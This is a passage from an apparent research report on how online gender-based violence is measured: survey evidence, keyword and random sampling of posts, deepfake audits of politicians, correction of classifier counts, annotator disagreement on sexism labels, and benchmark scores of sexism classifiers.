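In Posetti and colleagues' survey, 41% of the women said that online violence had led them to censor themselves on social media, and 19% said the same about their work. Since 30% of the women reported no online violence, the social media figure is probably close to 60% among those who had experienced it. These findings matter to the wider dispute over moderation because abuse can stop women from posting, just as excessive moderation can remove what they post.

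The share of women journalists who reported self-censoring on social media rose from 30% in 2020 to 45% in 2025. A change in the question's wording may have contributed to the rise. As Hicks quotes it, the 2020 survey asked how online violence affected a woman's "journalism practice" and her interaction with sources and audiences, while the 2025 survey asked her to tick her reactions to the violence. A woman who stopped posting about her family might not have mentioned it in 2020 but would tick the box in 2025.

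The figures show how many women hold back, but not what kinds of speech they give up. One participant, an Indian environmental journalist, described withdrawing from investigative reporting after local political activists confronted her relatives. She would be counted the same way as a woman who stays out of arguments about football.

If fear of abuse keeps women quiet, a law against online harassment could lead them to speak more. *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019), by the law professors Jonathon Penney and Danielle Citron, draws on a survey of American internet users about how such a law would affect what they did online. The results suggest that it would make women more willing to speak and take part, which is evidence against the assumption that any restriction on speech must reduce the total amount of it. However, people often mispredict their own behaviour, and the participants were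 responding to a law in the abstract rather than one they had seen police enforce.

Whether the effect appears in practice may well depend on enforcement. A quarter of the women in the Tipping Point survey had gone to the police, and only 10% of those, or roughly 16 women, said that charges followed. Of the same group, 27% met reluctance or refusal to investigate, and 24% felt that officers blamed them for the abuse. An activist in France said that prosecutors dismissed her complaint without investigating it, even though a government minister had reported the same campaign against her. Laws enforced this way seem unlikely to make anyone feel freer to speak. Penney and Citron's evidence concerns laws against harassers, so it doesn't show whether automated removal has the same benefit.

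### Towards figures that can be compared

Researchers can start from existing questionnaires instead of writing new ones. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit, has published a catalogue of tested survey instruments. *Understanding and Measuring Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence (TF-GBV)* (Devereux, De Filippo and colleagues, 2026) describes the population each instrument was designed for and how well it performs. The summary gives a total of 19 instruments, but the chapters list 18: three on cyberbullying, eight on abuse in relationships and seven on sexual violence.

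The catalogue reports how consistently each instrument measures its subject. A common measure of consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to a set of questions are related. It usually falls between 0 and 1, and values above 0.70 are generally considered acceptable. A high alpha doesn't mean that the questions cover every form of abuse. For example, ten questions about a partner checking a woman's phone could have a high alpha without measuring whether anyone has made fake nude images of her.

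Most of the instruments come from high-income settings, and Devereux and colleagues caution against assuming they will work elsewhere without adaptation. The researchers also found that most instruments measure victims' experiences and few measure what perpetrators do. No single instrument covers every form of abuse, and many were not designed to produce national estimates.

UN Women, the World Health Organization and UNFPA are drafting a statistical framework meant to give countries common definitions, variables and indicators, so that their figures can be compared. The work is due to run until 2028. In their September 2025 update, the agencies described survey measures in this field as "still nascent" and warned that inadequate ones could underestimate the violence. The choices still open include the time frame, which perpetrators to ask about, and whether the denominator should be all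 women or only some of them.

Survey designers also have to decide whether to ask about technology separately. They could first ask a woman whether her partner has threatened her, and then whether he used a phone or the internet to do it. This avoids counting the same threats twice, as online and offline violence, but it may miss abuse with no offline equivalent, such as deepfakes. A separate set of questions would cover deepfakes but make the survey longer and double counting more likely. The WHO is testing both approaches in its multi-country questionnaire.

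Technology also changes faster than official statistics can. If a country adds a question about nudification tools, its total may rise simply because the survey now covers abuse it used to miss. Keeping the old questions makes results comparable from year to year, but increasingly incomplete. For its March 2026 meeting, UN Women asked how data collection could keep pace with new forms of abuse and how countries could keep their measures stable enough to track change over time.

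## Counts of abuse in posts and on websites

Surveys depend on what women notice, remember and are willing to disclose. Researchers can avoid relying on this by counting the abuse itself, either by labelling posts or by searching websites for particular people. Such counts may also persuade officials who distrust testimony. Felicity Mulford, a researcher interviewed in the University of Manchester's *Working together for women's safety online*, says people in Ethiopia often dismissed women's accounts as one-offs because no data existed. However, these counts describe posts rather than women, and their meaning depends on how the researchers chose the posts.

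### Keyword searches and random samples

Most posts are harmless, so finding abuse by labelling a random sample is slow. If 0.5% of posts are abusive, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 50 abusive ones, too few to compare different kinds of abuse. Many researchers therefore collect and label only posts that contain at least one word from a list of slurs and other hostile words.

Searching for posts with a word list finds plenty of abuse to study, but it can't give a prevalence, or base rate. Suppose a platform has a million posts, 5,000 of them abusive, and a word list matches 20,000 posts, of which 4,000 are abusive. Someone who labels the matches will find that 20% are abusive, but the true share on the platform is 0.5%. The 20% is the precision of the word list. Adding ambiguous words to the list would lower it, and keeping only the worst slurs would raise it, even if the posts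 on the platform stayed the same. The search also misses 1,000 abusive posts. Many of these are likely to be covert, such as a proverb about disobedient wives, because covert abuse needs no slurs.

A random sample gives a prevalence with a calculable margin of error. For the sample of 10,000, the margin would be roughly 0.4 to 0.6%. HateDay, for example, is a dataset drawn at random from one day's tweets. Readers still need to know which posts the researchers sampled from. *Online Hate Speech In Jordan* (2025), by the London-based research institute ISD, reports that 15% of the posts and comments it collected from X over seven months were misogynistic. That figure would apply to all Jordanian posts on X only if the collection was a random sample of them.

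The best-known attempt to estimate abuse from a sample is Troll Patrol, which Amnesty International ran with the company Element AI and published in 2018. More than 6,500 volunteers labelled 288,000 tweets that mentioned 778 women politicians and journalists in Britain and the United States during 2017. The team chose the sample so that it could scale the results up to all tweets sent to these women that year. It estimated that 7.1% were abusive or "problematic", a milder category for hostile content that might not amount to abuse. That came to 1.1 million tweets, or one every 30 seconds. Black women were 84% more likely than white women to be mentioned in such tweets.

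The 7.1% applies to tweets that mentioned prominent women, so it was probably well above the share for Twitter as a whole. It is also no guide to the platform today, because Twitter has since become X, with a new owner and different moderation rules.

### What keyword samples can show

The Ethiopian research shows how far a large keyword count can be from a count of abuse. *Normalised and invisible* (2024), by the British non-profit Centre for Information Resilience, reports 327,343,548 posts containing at least one of 2,058 inflammatory words in Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrigna or English. The non-profit worked with the University of Manchester, and *Resources for Annotating Hate Speech in Social Media Platforms Used in Ethiopia* (Ibrahim, Mulford and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team narrowed these posts to the 7,005 that people labelled.

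| | X | Telegram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the team searched | The whole platform, but English posts only if from Ethiopia | 285 popular public channels | 300 prominent groups and profiles |
| Posts collected | 865,224 | 326,471,094 | 7,230 |
| Posts left after cleaning | 527,522 | 906,471 | 7,230 |
| Posts labelled | 2,634 | 2,107 | 2,264 |

Nearly all of the 327 million posts came from Telegram, and the team removed more than 99% of those as duplicates or very short posts. Annotators then labelled almost one in three of the remaining Facebook posts, but only one in 430 of the remaining Telegram posts. A combined percentage for all three platforms would therefore give Facebook far more weight than its share of the matches.

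Ibrahim and colleagues call their word list "a high-recall but low-precision approach", meant to catch as much as possible and leave the judgement to annotators. Some of the words puzzled local partners who saw a draft, because they are not hateful on their own. The list is useful for studying what hate speech looks like. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Research on Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in Ethiopia* (2024) found that women and girls received more stereotypes and mockery than men and boys, and less aggressive hate. Insults made up a larger share of the hate on X than on Telegram, where threats made up a larger share.

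Even these comparisons depend partly on the list. If it has more words for mocking women than for mocking men, the search will find more mockery of women. The same caution applies to *Normalised and invisible*, an AFP story published by Ahram Online, which reported that women and girls face more online hate than men, "at almost 78 percent of the total". That total can only be hate speech among the labelled posts, not all hate on Ethiopian social media.

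*No Safe Scroll* (2025), a follow-up by the Centre for Information Resilience, collected about 9.3 million comments from YouTube and TikTok and labelled 17,082 of them. Insults made up 44.9% of the hate speech against women and girls, and claims that they are inferior made up 25.8%. Before the labelling, a classifier filtered out comments it classed as harmless, but only in English and Amharic, because the team lacked suitable models for the other two languages. The labelled English comments could therefore contain more hate than the Tigrigna ones even if hate were equally common in both languages online.

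The Centre for Information Resilience says it could not compare how common gendered hate was on the two platforms because it collected different amounts of data from each. It also collected many of the comments long after they were posted, so the worst may already have been removed. This problem is common in counts of old posts. A platform that removes threats quickly will look milder than one that leaves them up, so the counts fairly represent what readers see but not what people write.

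*Online Misogyny in the Levant*, published in October 2026 by the Arab digital-rights organisation 7amleh, analyses 58,798 abusive posts in Levantine Arabic from Facebook and X, dated 1 January to 22 April 2026. Because the sample contains only abusive posts, it can't show how common abuse is, but it does show who receives it. Language that degrades women appears in 55.2% of the posts, but only 21.3% of the posts address a woman. Men are the targets of 46.3% of the misogynistic posts, typically through an insult to a mother, sister or wife who isn't part of the conversation.

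About 32,500 posts degrade women, and about 15,000 of these are sent to men. Only about 12,500 posts of any kind are sent to women, so misogynistic posts in this collection reach men more often than women. Counting misogynistic language would therefore give about two and a half times as many posts as counting abuse sent to women, and both counts would be correct. A survey of women would miss most of the difference, because few of the mothers, sisters and wives insulted in posts to men ever see them. 7amleh argues that platform rules miss these posts too. Harassment rules cover attacks on an identifiable person, and hate-speech rules cover attacks on a group as a group.

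Only 18% of the posts that degrade women reached the highest severity level, compared with 53.6% of abuse without gendered language. 7amleh suggests that severity scales built around physical violence underrate sexual degradation and attacks on a woman's honour. The percentages don't show whether this is right, since they would be the same if gendered abuse were less dangerous on average. Either way, a platform that reserves its automatic filters for high-severity violations, as Meta has said it does, would probably leave much of this abuse for users to report.

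### Searching websites for named politicians

Researchers can avoid word lists by starting from a complete list of people. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for fake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photos of women. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation ran the audit from 26 to 30 September 2026, using Google's search tools. It found 50 members who were "depicted in or associated with" fake sexual images. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

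"Associated with" covers several quite different situations, and many members were in more than one.

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images that are still online | 8 |
| A page that puts the member's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| An active page, raw material or a request for images under the member's name | 11 |
| A search result whose content is no longer findable | 37 |
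| A search result from a website that has been shut down | 26 |

Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, or roughly one in 35 women in the Parliament. The pages in the second row may contain no fake image, but they give a visitor a photo and the means to make one. In the fourth row, the content may have been deleted or may never have existed, since some websites use politicians' names to attract searches. The first three rows cover between 22 and 41 different members, so the audit found only leftover search results for the other 9 to 28 of the 50.

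News reports left out these distinctions. *Una de cada seis eurodiputadas, afectadas por contenido pornográfico 'deepfake' en línea* (2026), an EFE news agency story in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reported that at least 46 women and four men had appeared in fake pornographic images. The audit supports that statement for eight women. A leftover search result can still hurt a politician whose constituents look up her name, but that harm differs from the harm of a fake nude that anyone can open.

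The audit could also have missed images, because Google shows only pages it has indexed and the search would not find a picture in a private chat or one posted without a name. Eight is therefore best read as the minimum number of members who appear in manipulated images, and the figure of 50 is not an estimate of that number.

An earlier audit by the same think tank found a similar gap between women and men. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched 160 websites for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men. Eight of the nine men appeared only in search results whose links no longer worked. After adjustment for age, seniority and other factors, women's odds of appearing were 33 times men's. About one in 14 women appeared, less than half the rate in the later audit of the European Parliament. That audit searched 40 more websites, which could explain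 some of the difference.

Shultz also tested the method on 100 invented names, and seven of them matched real adult performers. At that rate, 5,872 names would produce about 410 false matches, but the audit found only 147 people. Presumably the researchers discarded such matches when they checked the real names, or the name generator produced unusually common ones.

### Correcting a classifier's count

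The same problem affects studies that use a classifier to count abuse in millions of posts. The share of posts the classifier flags differs from the share that is abusive, but researchers can correct for the difference if they know the classifier's recall and specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate).

Flagged posts come from two groups. The classifier flags abusive posts at a rate equal to its recall, and harmless posts at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. Adding the two groups together and solving for the share of abusive posts gives:

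true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 6% of posts. The true share of abusive posts is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 1.3%. Out of 10,000 posts, 133 would be abusive, and the classifier would flag 107 of them along with 493 harmless posts. Reporting 6% as the share of abusive posts would overstate it more than fourfold.

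The correction depends on accurate error rates, and here specificity matters much more than recall. If the specificity were 0.96, the true share would be 2.6%. If it were 0.94, the true share would be zero, because false positives alone would account for every flagged post. Changing the recall from 0.80 to 0.70 only moves the answer from 1.3% to 1.5%. Researchers therefore need a very precise estimate of the specificity, measured on the same kind of posts they are counting. A figure from a test on English tweets may be badly wrong for Arabic comments on Facebook.

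Many studies report the share of text that a classifier flags without correcting for its errors. Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *The Radicalization Pipeline*, followed 195 active members of r/incels, a misogynistic community that Reddit banned in 2017. A classifier flagged more hate speech in their posts after they joined, but less in their comments. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, correcting for them would change the size of these shifts but not their direction. However, the error rates could have changed if new members picked up the community's coded vocabulary. Bertani and colleagues also suggest that the hate in comments may have become subtler, in which case the classifier could have missed more of it even if the amount had not fallen.

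The team also trained models to predict who would join the community. The best one had 91% precision and 89% recall in a test with equal numbers of future members and other users. The full data, however, contained 195 members and 293,098 others. At the same error rates, the model would correctly identify about 173 members and wrongly flag nearly 25,000 other people, so its precision would be below 1%.

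### From posts to people

The small share of posts that are abusive is compatible with surveys in which between 16 and 58% of women report online abuse, because a woman who uses social media receives many posts. Suppose that 0.5% of replies are abusive and that each reply is independent of the others. The chance that 200 replies are all harmless is then 0.995^200, or about 37%, so a woman who receives 200 replies has about a 63% chance of at least one abusive reply. With 20 replies, her chance would be about 10%, and with 1,000 it would be over 99%. Women who are journalists or politicians tend to receive more replies than other women, so they would receive more abuse even if nobody singled them out. This helps to explain why they report so much more of it.

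The assumption of independence fails in a pile-on, because each abusive reply makes others more likely. This clustering concentrates a given amount of abuse on fewer women, each of whom receives far more of it. For example, if 100 women receive 200 replies each and 100 of the 20,000 replies are abusive, about 63 women receive some abuse when it is spread at random. If the abuse all arrives in two pile-ons of 50 replies, each against one woman, only two women do. The share of abusive replies is 0.5% in both cases, so the number of women abused can't be worked out from that share alone.

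Troll Patrol's 1.1 million tweets average about four a day for each woman, but the average would be the same whether every woman received four or a few received hundreds. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by grouping posts by recipient. 7amleh did this and found 998 targets, 137 of them women, who had each received abuse from at least five accounts over 30 days or more. A platform that assesses one account at a time can miss abuse that comes from several accounts.

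## Whether people agree on what is sexist or abusive

Every count of abusive posts and every test of a classifier depends on the people who labelled the posts. Much of the evidence on how much labellers agree comes from datasets of sexism, which is a broader category than online gender-based violence, but researchers produce the labels for both in the same way.

### How a post gets its label

EDOS is a carefully labelled English dataset of 20,000 comments from Reddit and the social network Gab. Kirk, Yin and colleagues wrote guidelines with definitions, examples and edge cases, then trained 19 annotators who had passed a 200-post test (*SemEval-2023 Task 10*, 2023). Three annotators decided whether each comment was sexist and, if it was, chose one of 11 detailed categories, such as threats of harm or backhanded compliments.

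Many research teams settle disagreements by majority vote, so a comment that two of three annotators call sexist gets the same label as one that all three call sexist. The alternative is adjudication by experts, which Kirk and colleagues used whenever their three annotators were not unanimous on whether a comment was sexist. With either method, researchers usually train the classifier only on the final label, which does not show how divided the annotators were.

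### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of posts that get the same label from different people. It can look high even when annotators agree on almost none of the abuse. In this invented example, two annotators label 100 posts under two conditions:

| | Abuse is rare | Abuse is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say abusive | 2 | 42 |
| Only one says abusive | 16 | 16 |
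| Both say harmless | 82 | 42 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | 0.68 |

When abuse is rare, two annotators can agree on most labels but disagree about which posts are abusive. For example, if each calls ten out of 100 posts abusive but they have only two of those posts in common, they agree on 84 of the 100 labels. If both had picked ten posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, nearly all of them "harmless".

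Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that would result from shuffling their labels at random among the posts:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the first column, the annotators disagree on 16% of posts and would disagree on about 18.1% by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.181, or 0.12. In the second column, they would disagree on about 50% by chance, so the same 16% gives a much higher alpha of about 0.68. Some researchers instead report Fleiss' kappa, which makes a similar correction for chance.

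Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 43 crowd workers in the United Kingdom relabel 1,600 posts from EDOS and another English dataset. The workers' majority vote matched the original label on 70.8% of posts, but alpha was only 0.25. Among the workers themselves, alpha was 0.02, barely distinguishable from random labelling. Carelessness could explain some of this disagreement. The workers all had high approval ratings, but Kirk and colleagues had found in pilot tests that crowd workers labelled less consistently than trained annotators.

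### How much annotators disagree

Annotators of the English tweets in the EXIST 2024 dataset differed widely in how often they called a tweet sexist. Six annotators labelled each of the 3,260 tweets. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* that the 348 annotators called 41.8% of their tweets sexist on average, but individual rates ranged from 10.5% to 93%.

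Each group of six annotators saw a different batch of about 57 tweets, so some of this range reflects the tweets rather than the people. But chance differences between batches can't explain most of it. If all the annotators had applied the same standard to randomly chosen batches, nearly all their rates would have fallen between about 22% and 62%. Annotators also differed from others who read the same tweets. They agreed with their group's majority 84.7% of the time on average, but the lowest figure was 43.5%.

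Annotators can disagree even about threats. *Explaining Matters* (Khan, Jhumka and Pergola, 2025) examined the 80 EDOS comments whose final label was "threats of harm". All three annotators chose the same category for only 16.2% of them, and chose three different categories for 43.7%. These figures measure agreement on the detailed category, not on whether a comment is sexist. If a man writes that a woman deserves a beating, one annotator might call it a threat, another incitement and a third an expression of hatred, though all three consider it sexist. The category still matters on a platform that handles threats more urgently than insults.

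Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, measured agreement on online gender-based violence itself. ALTO is the dataset of 3,022 posts that Meedan built with its partners in Africa and Jordan. Two women labelled the posts in each language, and an expert settled their disagreements. Alpha ranged from about 0.40 to 0.66:

| What annotators had to decide | Levantine Arabic | African French | Swahili |
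|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the post is about women or gender minorities | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Which broad type of abuse it contains, if any | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Which subtype | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Zhang and colleagues call this moderate, and note that an earlier study of English hate speech reported an alpha of 0.34 to 0.46. The lowest figure in the table is for the decision that sounds easiest. When the team met to discuss early disagreements, they found that the guidelines did not explain how to label posts that insult men with female slurs. They decided that such posts are gendered but usually not online gender-based violence, except when the slurs are extreme enough to distress women who read them. Annotators then relabelled the earlier posts.

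### Disagreement among careful annotators

Low agreement can come from carelessness, missing context or different standards, and researchers can't tell these causes apart in most datasets. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, come closer to doing so with MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects. They collected comments from 68 videos on subjects such as marriage, work and women's dress, and oversampled those that a language model had predicted to be sexist, so the share of sexist comments in MuDAS is not an estimate of the share on YouTube.

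Three native speakers of each dialect, two men and one woman, labelled all the comments in that dialect. They had to be nationals of the country who were born there and still lived there.

| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2,257 | 2,149 | 2,325 | 6,731 |
| Sexist by majority vote | 42.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% | 42.3% |
| Annotators not unanimous | 37.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
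| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Lowest and highest share that one annotator called sexist | 37–49% | 32–36% | 33–55% | 32–55% |

The annotators disagreed on about a third of the comments, and carelessness explains little of this. Bazaid and Zubiaga included 450 comments with clear answers, and every annotator labelled at least 95% of them correctly. When comments came up again in a later batch, annotators repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average.

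The three Moroccan annotators read the same comments, so the gap between 33% and 55% must come from the annotators. In EXIST, some of the range may have other causes. The differences between dialects are harder to interpret, partly because three people can't represent the views of a country. The Egyptian comments may have been clearer, or the three Egyptian annotators may have thought alike.

### Fixed rules or a record of opinions

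A research team can tell annotators to apply a rule whatever they think of it, or ask for their own opinions and keep the differences. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how much the instructions matter by giving the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
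| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not raise agreement, so giving annotators a one-sentence official definition may not be enough to make them apply it consistently. Detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal. This doesn't show that the guidelines are right, though, since people can also apply a bad rule consistently.

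The main argument for fixed rules is that platforms have to enforce a policy. A user who loses a post should be able to find out which rule it broke, and the decision shouldn't depend on which annotators labelled the training data. Critics can also challenge specific written rules, and disagreements help reveal gaps in them, as they did for ALTO. The drawback is that whoever writes the rules decides which view of sexism counts. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people may legitimately disagree about where to draw the line, and that any classifier trained on EDOS will inherit its makers' values.

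Recording each annotator's opinion preserves minority views and shows which posts divide people. But representing a population takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post, and when they disagree, it is hard to tell a sincere difference of opinion from a mistake. The data are also poorly suited to training a classifier to follow one policy.

Fixed rules seem better for decisions about removal, because the people affected need to know what is forbidden. But using fixed rules doesn't require discarding the individual labels. MuDAS has detailed guidelines and also keeps every annotator's decision, so other researchers can see where the guidelines left room for judgement.

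### Women-only and mixed panels

Researchers have mostly selected annotators for having studied gender or linguistics, but also by region, native language or feminist views, according to *Divided by discipline?* (Dutta, Banducci and Camargo, 2024). EDOS and ALTO used only women as annotators. Kirk and colleagues did so for EDOS to reduce implicit bias and involve the people whom sexism harms most. Zhang and colleagues add that members of a targeted group often judge abuse differently from the majority, so a majority vote on a mixed panel can erase their view. Without deliberate recruitment, very few women may take part. For *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa*, Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse (2025) asked native speakers to define sexism and give examples, and 87.1% of participants were men.

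One reason to use a mixed panel is that an all-women panel leaves out other targets of abuse, such as gay men, as Zhang and colleagues accept. A mixed panel may also better reflect the range of people whose posts a platform moderates.

There is also little evidence that gender determines how people label posts. In EXIST, Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant link between annotators' labelling style and their gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. In Jiang and colleagues' study, men were more likely than women to call a post sexist, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

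Workers' attitudes predicted their labels better. Workers who strongly favoured social hierarchies, or who were hostile to women's demands for equality, called fewer posts sexist. Workers with high authoritarianism scores called more posts sexist, though the effect was not significant for the highest scorers. These findings are tentative because there were only 43 workers.

The results suggest that an all-women panel won't necessarily be stricter than a mixed one. Women and men may still notice different abuse, because two groups can flag the same number of posts but choose different ones. For example, a woman who has received "advice" about staying at home may recognise covert abuse that a man reads as kindness. That is a good reason to have women well represented on any panel, but they still need training, and even ALTO's pairs of trained women often disagreed.

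### Three ways to train on divided labels

Bazaid and Zubiaga used MuDAS to compare three ways of training a classifier. Suppose two of three annotators call a comment sexist. A model trained on majority labels learns that the comment is sexist, as if the vote had been unanimous. A model trained on label shares learns to predict two-thirds. A model trained on each annotator's labels has a separate output for each person and learns to predict "yes", "yes" and "no".

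The table gives average results for two Arabic language models, trained and tested on each dialect separately. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall, averaged over the sexist and non-sexist classes. A perfect classifier scores 1. The last column is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators who called a comment sexist.

| Trained on | Macro-F1 | Gap in vote share |
|---|---|---|
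| Majority labels | 0.751 | 25 points |
| Label shares | 0.751 | 24 points |
| Individual annotators | 0.755 | 24 points |

The methods predicted the majority label about equally well. Majority labels are the simplest to use, and a team that only needs a yes-or-no decision loses little by training on them. But they don't record how divided the annotators were, so a model can't learn this from them.

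Training on label shares generally brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments, but moved them further away on unanimous ones. For one of the models, trained on all three dialects together, the gap shrank by about 13 points on contested comments and grew by about 5 on unanimous ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga think the predictions had mostly shifted towards the middle of the scale, which would explain both changes.

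Training on individual annotators' labels gave the smallest average gap and preserves information about who disagreed. But the benefit varied between dialects, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The model is also trained to reproduce the judgements of only three people, and Bazaid and Zubiaga did not test whether it could predict anyone else's.

None of the methods reliably identified which comments were contested. The models trained on label shares sometimes marked far too many as contested, in one case 56% of comments when the true figure was 25%. This is disappointing because reliable identification would let a platform remove clear abuse automatically and send only contested comments to human reviewers.

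### What a single score hides

The models trained on majority labels and the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed with the majority label on 30 to 45% of contested comments, compared with 9 to 23% of unanimous ones. If disagreeing with the majority counts as an error, one of the three annotators is also wrong whenever they split two to one. The average annotator would therefore score about 89% across MuDAS, even though their own votes helped decide the labels. A classifier that scored 100% would agree with the majority more often than the average annotator does.

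Classifiers with the same overall score can also make very different mistakes. Suppose a third of comments are contested. One classifier is right on 90% of the unanimous comments and 60% of the contested ones, while another is right on 80% of both. Each has an accuracy of 80%, but the second makes twice as many mistakes on the unanimous comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga also found that, among models with similar scores, some flagged too much and others too little.

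The choice of test posts can also raise a score. Zhang and colleagues used only 2,117 of ALTO's 3,022 posts in their experiments, leaving out those with serious unresolved disagreements. This avoids testing a model against doubtful labels, but a platform has to decide on the doubtful posts too. Labels can also be plainly mistaken. When two of EDOS's creators reviewed 100 comments that the ten best systems had all got wrong, they judged the human label wrong in 24.

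More careful labelling would correct some of those mistakes, but researchers would still have to decide whose judgement should count. Among the Moroccan comments in MuDAS, 28% count as sexist if all three annotators must agree, 49% if two are enough, and 63% if one is. Requiring unanimity protects people who write contested comments, while accepting a single vote means that a woman's objection counts even if the two men on her panel disagree.

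## How well text classifiers find abuse

Since 2018, researchers have compared classifiers mainly through shared tasks, in which many teams build classifiers for the same labelled posts. A high score means that a classifier closely matches one set of annotators' labels on posts the organisers chose. Abuse is usually far more common in those posts than on a platform, so most published scores are a poor guide to how well a classifier would work there.

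### Shared tests since 2018

In an early task, Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI), teams had to decide whether a tweet was misogynistic, what kind of misogyny it contained and what sort of target it had. Fersini, Rosso and Anzovino (2018), in *Overview of the task on automatic misogyny identification at IberEval 2018*, report entries from 11 teams for English and Spanish tweets. An Italian and English edition followed the same year, with six teams for Italian and ten for English, according to *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)*. Simple methods did well at this stage. The system in *CrotoneMilano for AMI at Evalita2018* used only short sequences of text as clues, yet came second in Italian at identifying misogynistic tweets.

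In 2019, HatEval covered hate speech against women and immigrants on Twitter. When AMI returned in 2020, Fersini, Nozza and Rosso added a subtask on model fairness. Kirk and colleagues' dataset of comments, EDOS, followed in 2023. It has three levels of difficulty: whether a comment is sexist, which of four broad categories it belongs to, and which of 11 detailed ones.

The longest-running series is EXIST, which began in 2021 and covers sexism in a broad sense, from open misogyny to subtle stereotypes. Its first four editions attracted 223 teams from more than 50 countries, according to EXIST. The 2025 edition tested systems on tweets, memes and TikTok videos (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of EXIST 2025*). In 2026 the organisers dropped tweets and recorded people's eye movements and other physical reactions as they looked at memes and videos. Memes are harder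 to classify because their meaning often depends on how the words and picture fit together. *MEMEWEAVER* (Italiani, Gimeno-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reached an F1 of 0.77 on a standard set of misogynistic memes.

### The F1 score

Most of these tasks rank systems by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A system that flags nearly everything might have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. Their ordinary average is 0.51, but the F1 score is 0.04.

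The hypothetical classifier from the first section, which scored 20 abusive and 80 harmless posts, has an F1 of 0.57 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.73 at 0.6 and 0.63 at 0.9, so 0.6 is the best of the three by F1. But F1 gives missed abuse and wrongly flagged posts the same weight. A platform may want to weight them differently, because missing a death threat is worse than sending a harmless post to a reviewer, while deleting a harmless post may be worse than leaving up a crude joke. A system with 90% precision and 60% recall also has the same F1 as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, although the first misses four times as much abuse.

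Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for abusive posts and the F1 for harmless ones. It is usually higher than the F1 for abusive posts alone because harmless posts are easier to classify correctly. At a threshold of 0.6, the invented classifier has a macro-F1 of 0.83. A classifier that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.44 on the same posts, so a macro-F1 of 0.7 is less impressive than it looks.

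### Scores on English and Spanish posts

*When in Doubt, Consult* (Alajmi and Pergola, 2025) compared several kinds of system on EXIST 2025 and EDOS. The table's first column gives the F1 for sexist tweets, and the others give macro-F1.

| | EXIST: sexist or not | EDOS: sexist or not | EDOS: 4 categories | EDOS: 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.454 | 0.338 |
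| Best earlier system | 0.817 | 0.882 | 0.733 | 0.602 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 0.809 | 0.899 | 0.628 | 0.419 |
| The same model, with an AI panel for uncertain posts | 0.823 | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.590 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on labelled examples. After fine-tuning, the small model in the table (3 billion parameters) easily beat GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from late 2025.

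GPT-5.2's result doesn't show that large language models are bad at recognising sexism. Its prompt was a short instruction with no examples, so it didn't specify what the makers of EDOS count as sexist, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The wording of the prompt also matters. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) tested five prompts on eight versions of OpenAI's models, using posts from EXIST 2023. The average macro-F1 was 0.66 when the prompt simply asked whether a post was sexist and 0.73 when it included a checklist of five criteria. Fine-tuning one of the models, GPT-4o, on about 5,500 posts raised its score from 0.72 to 0.82.

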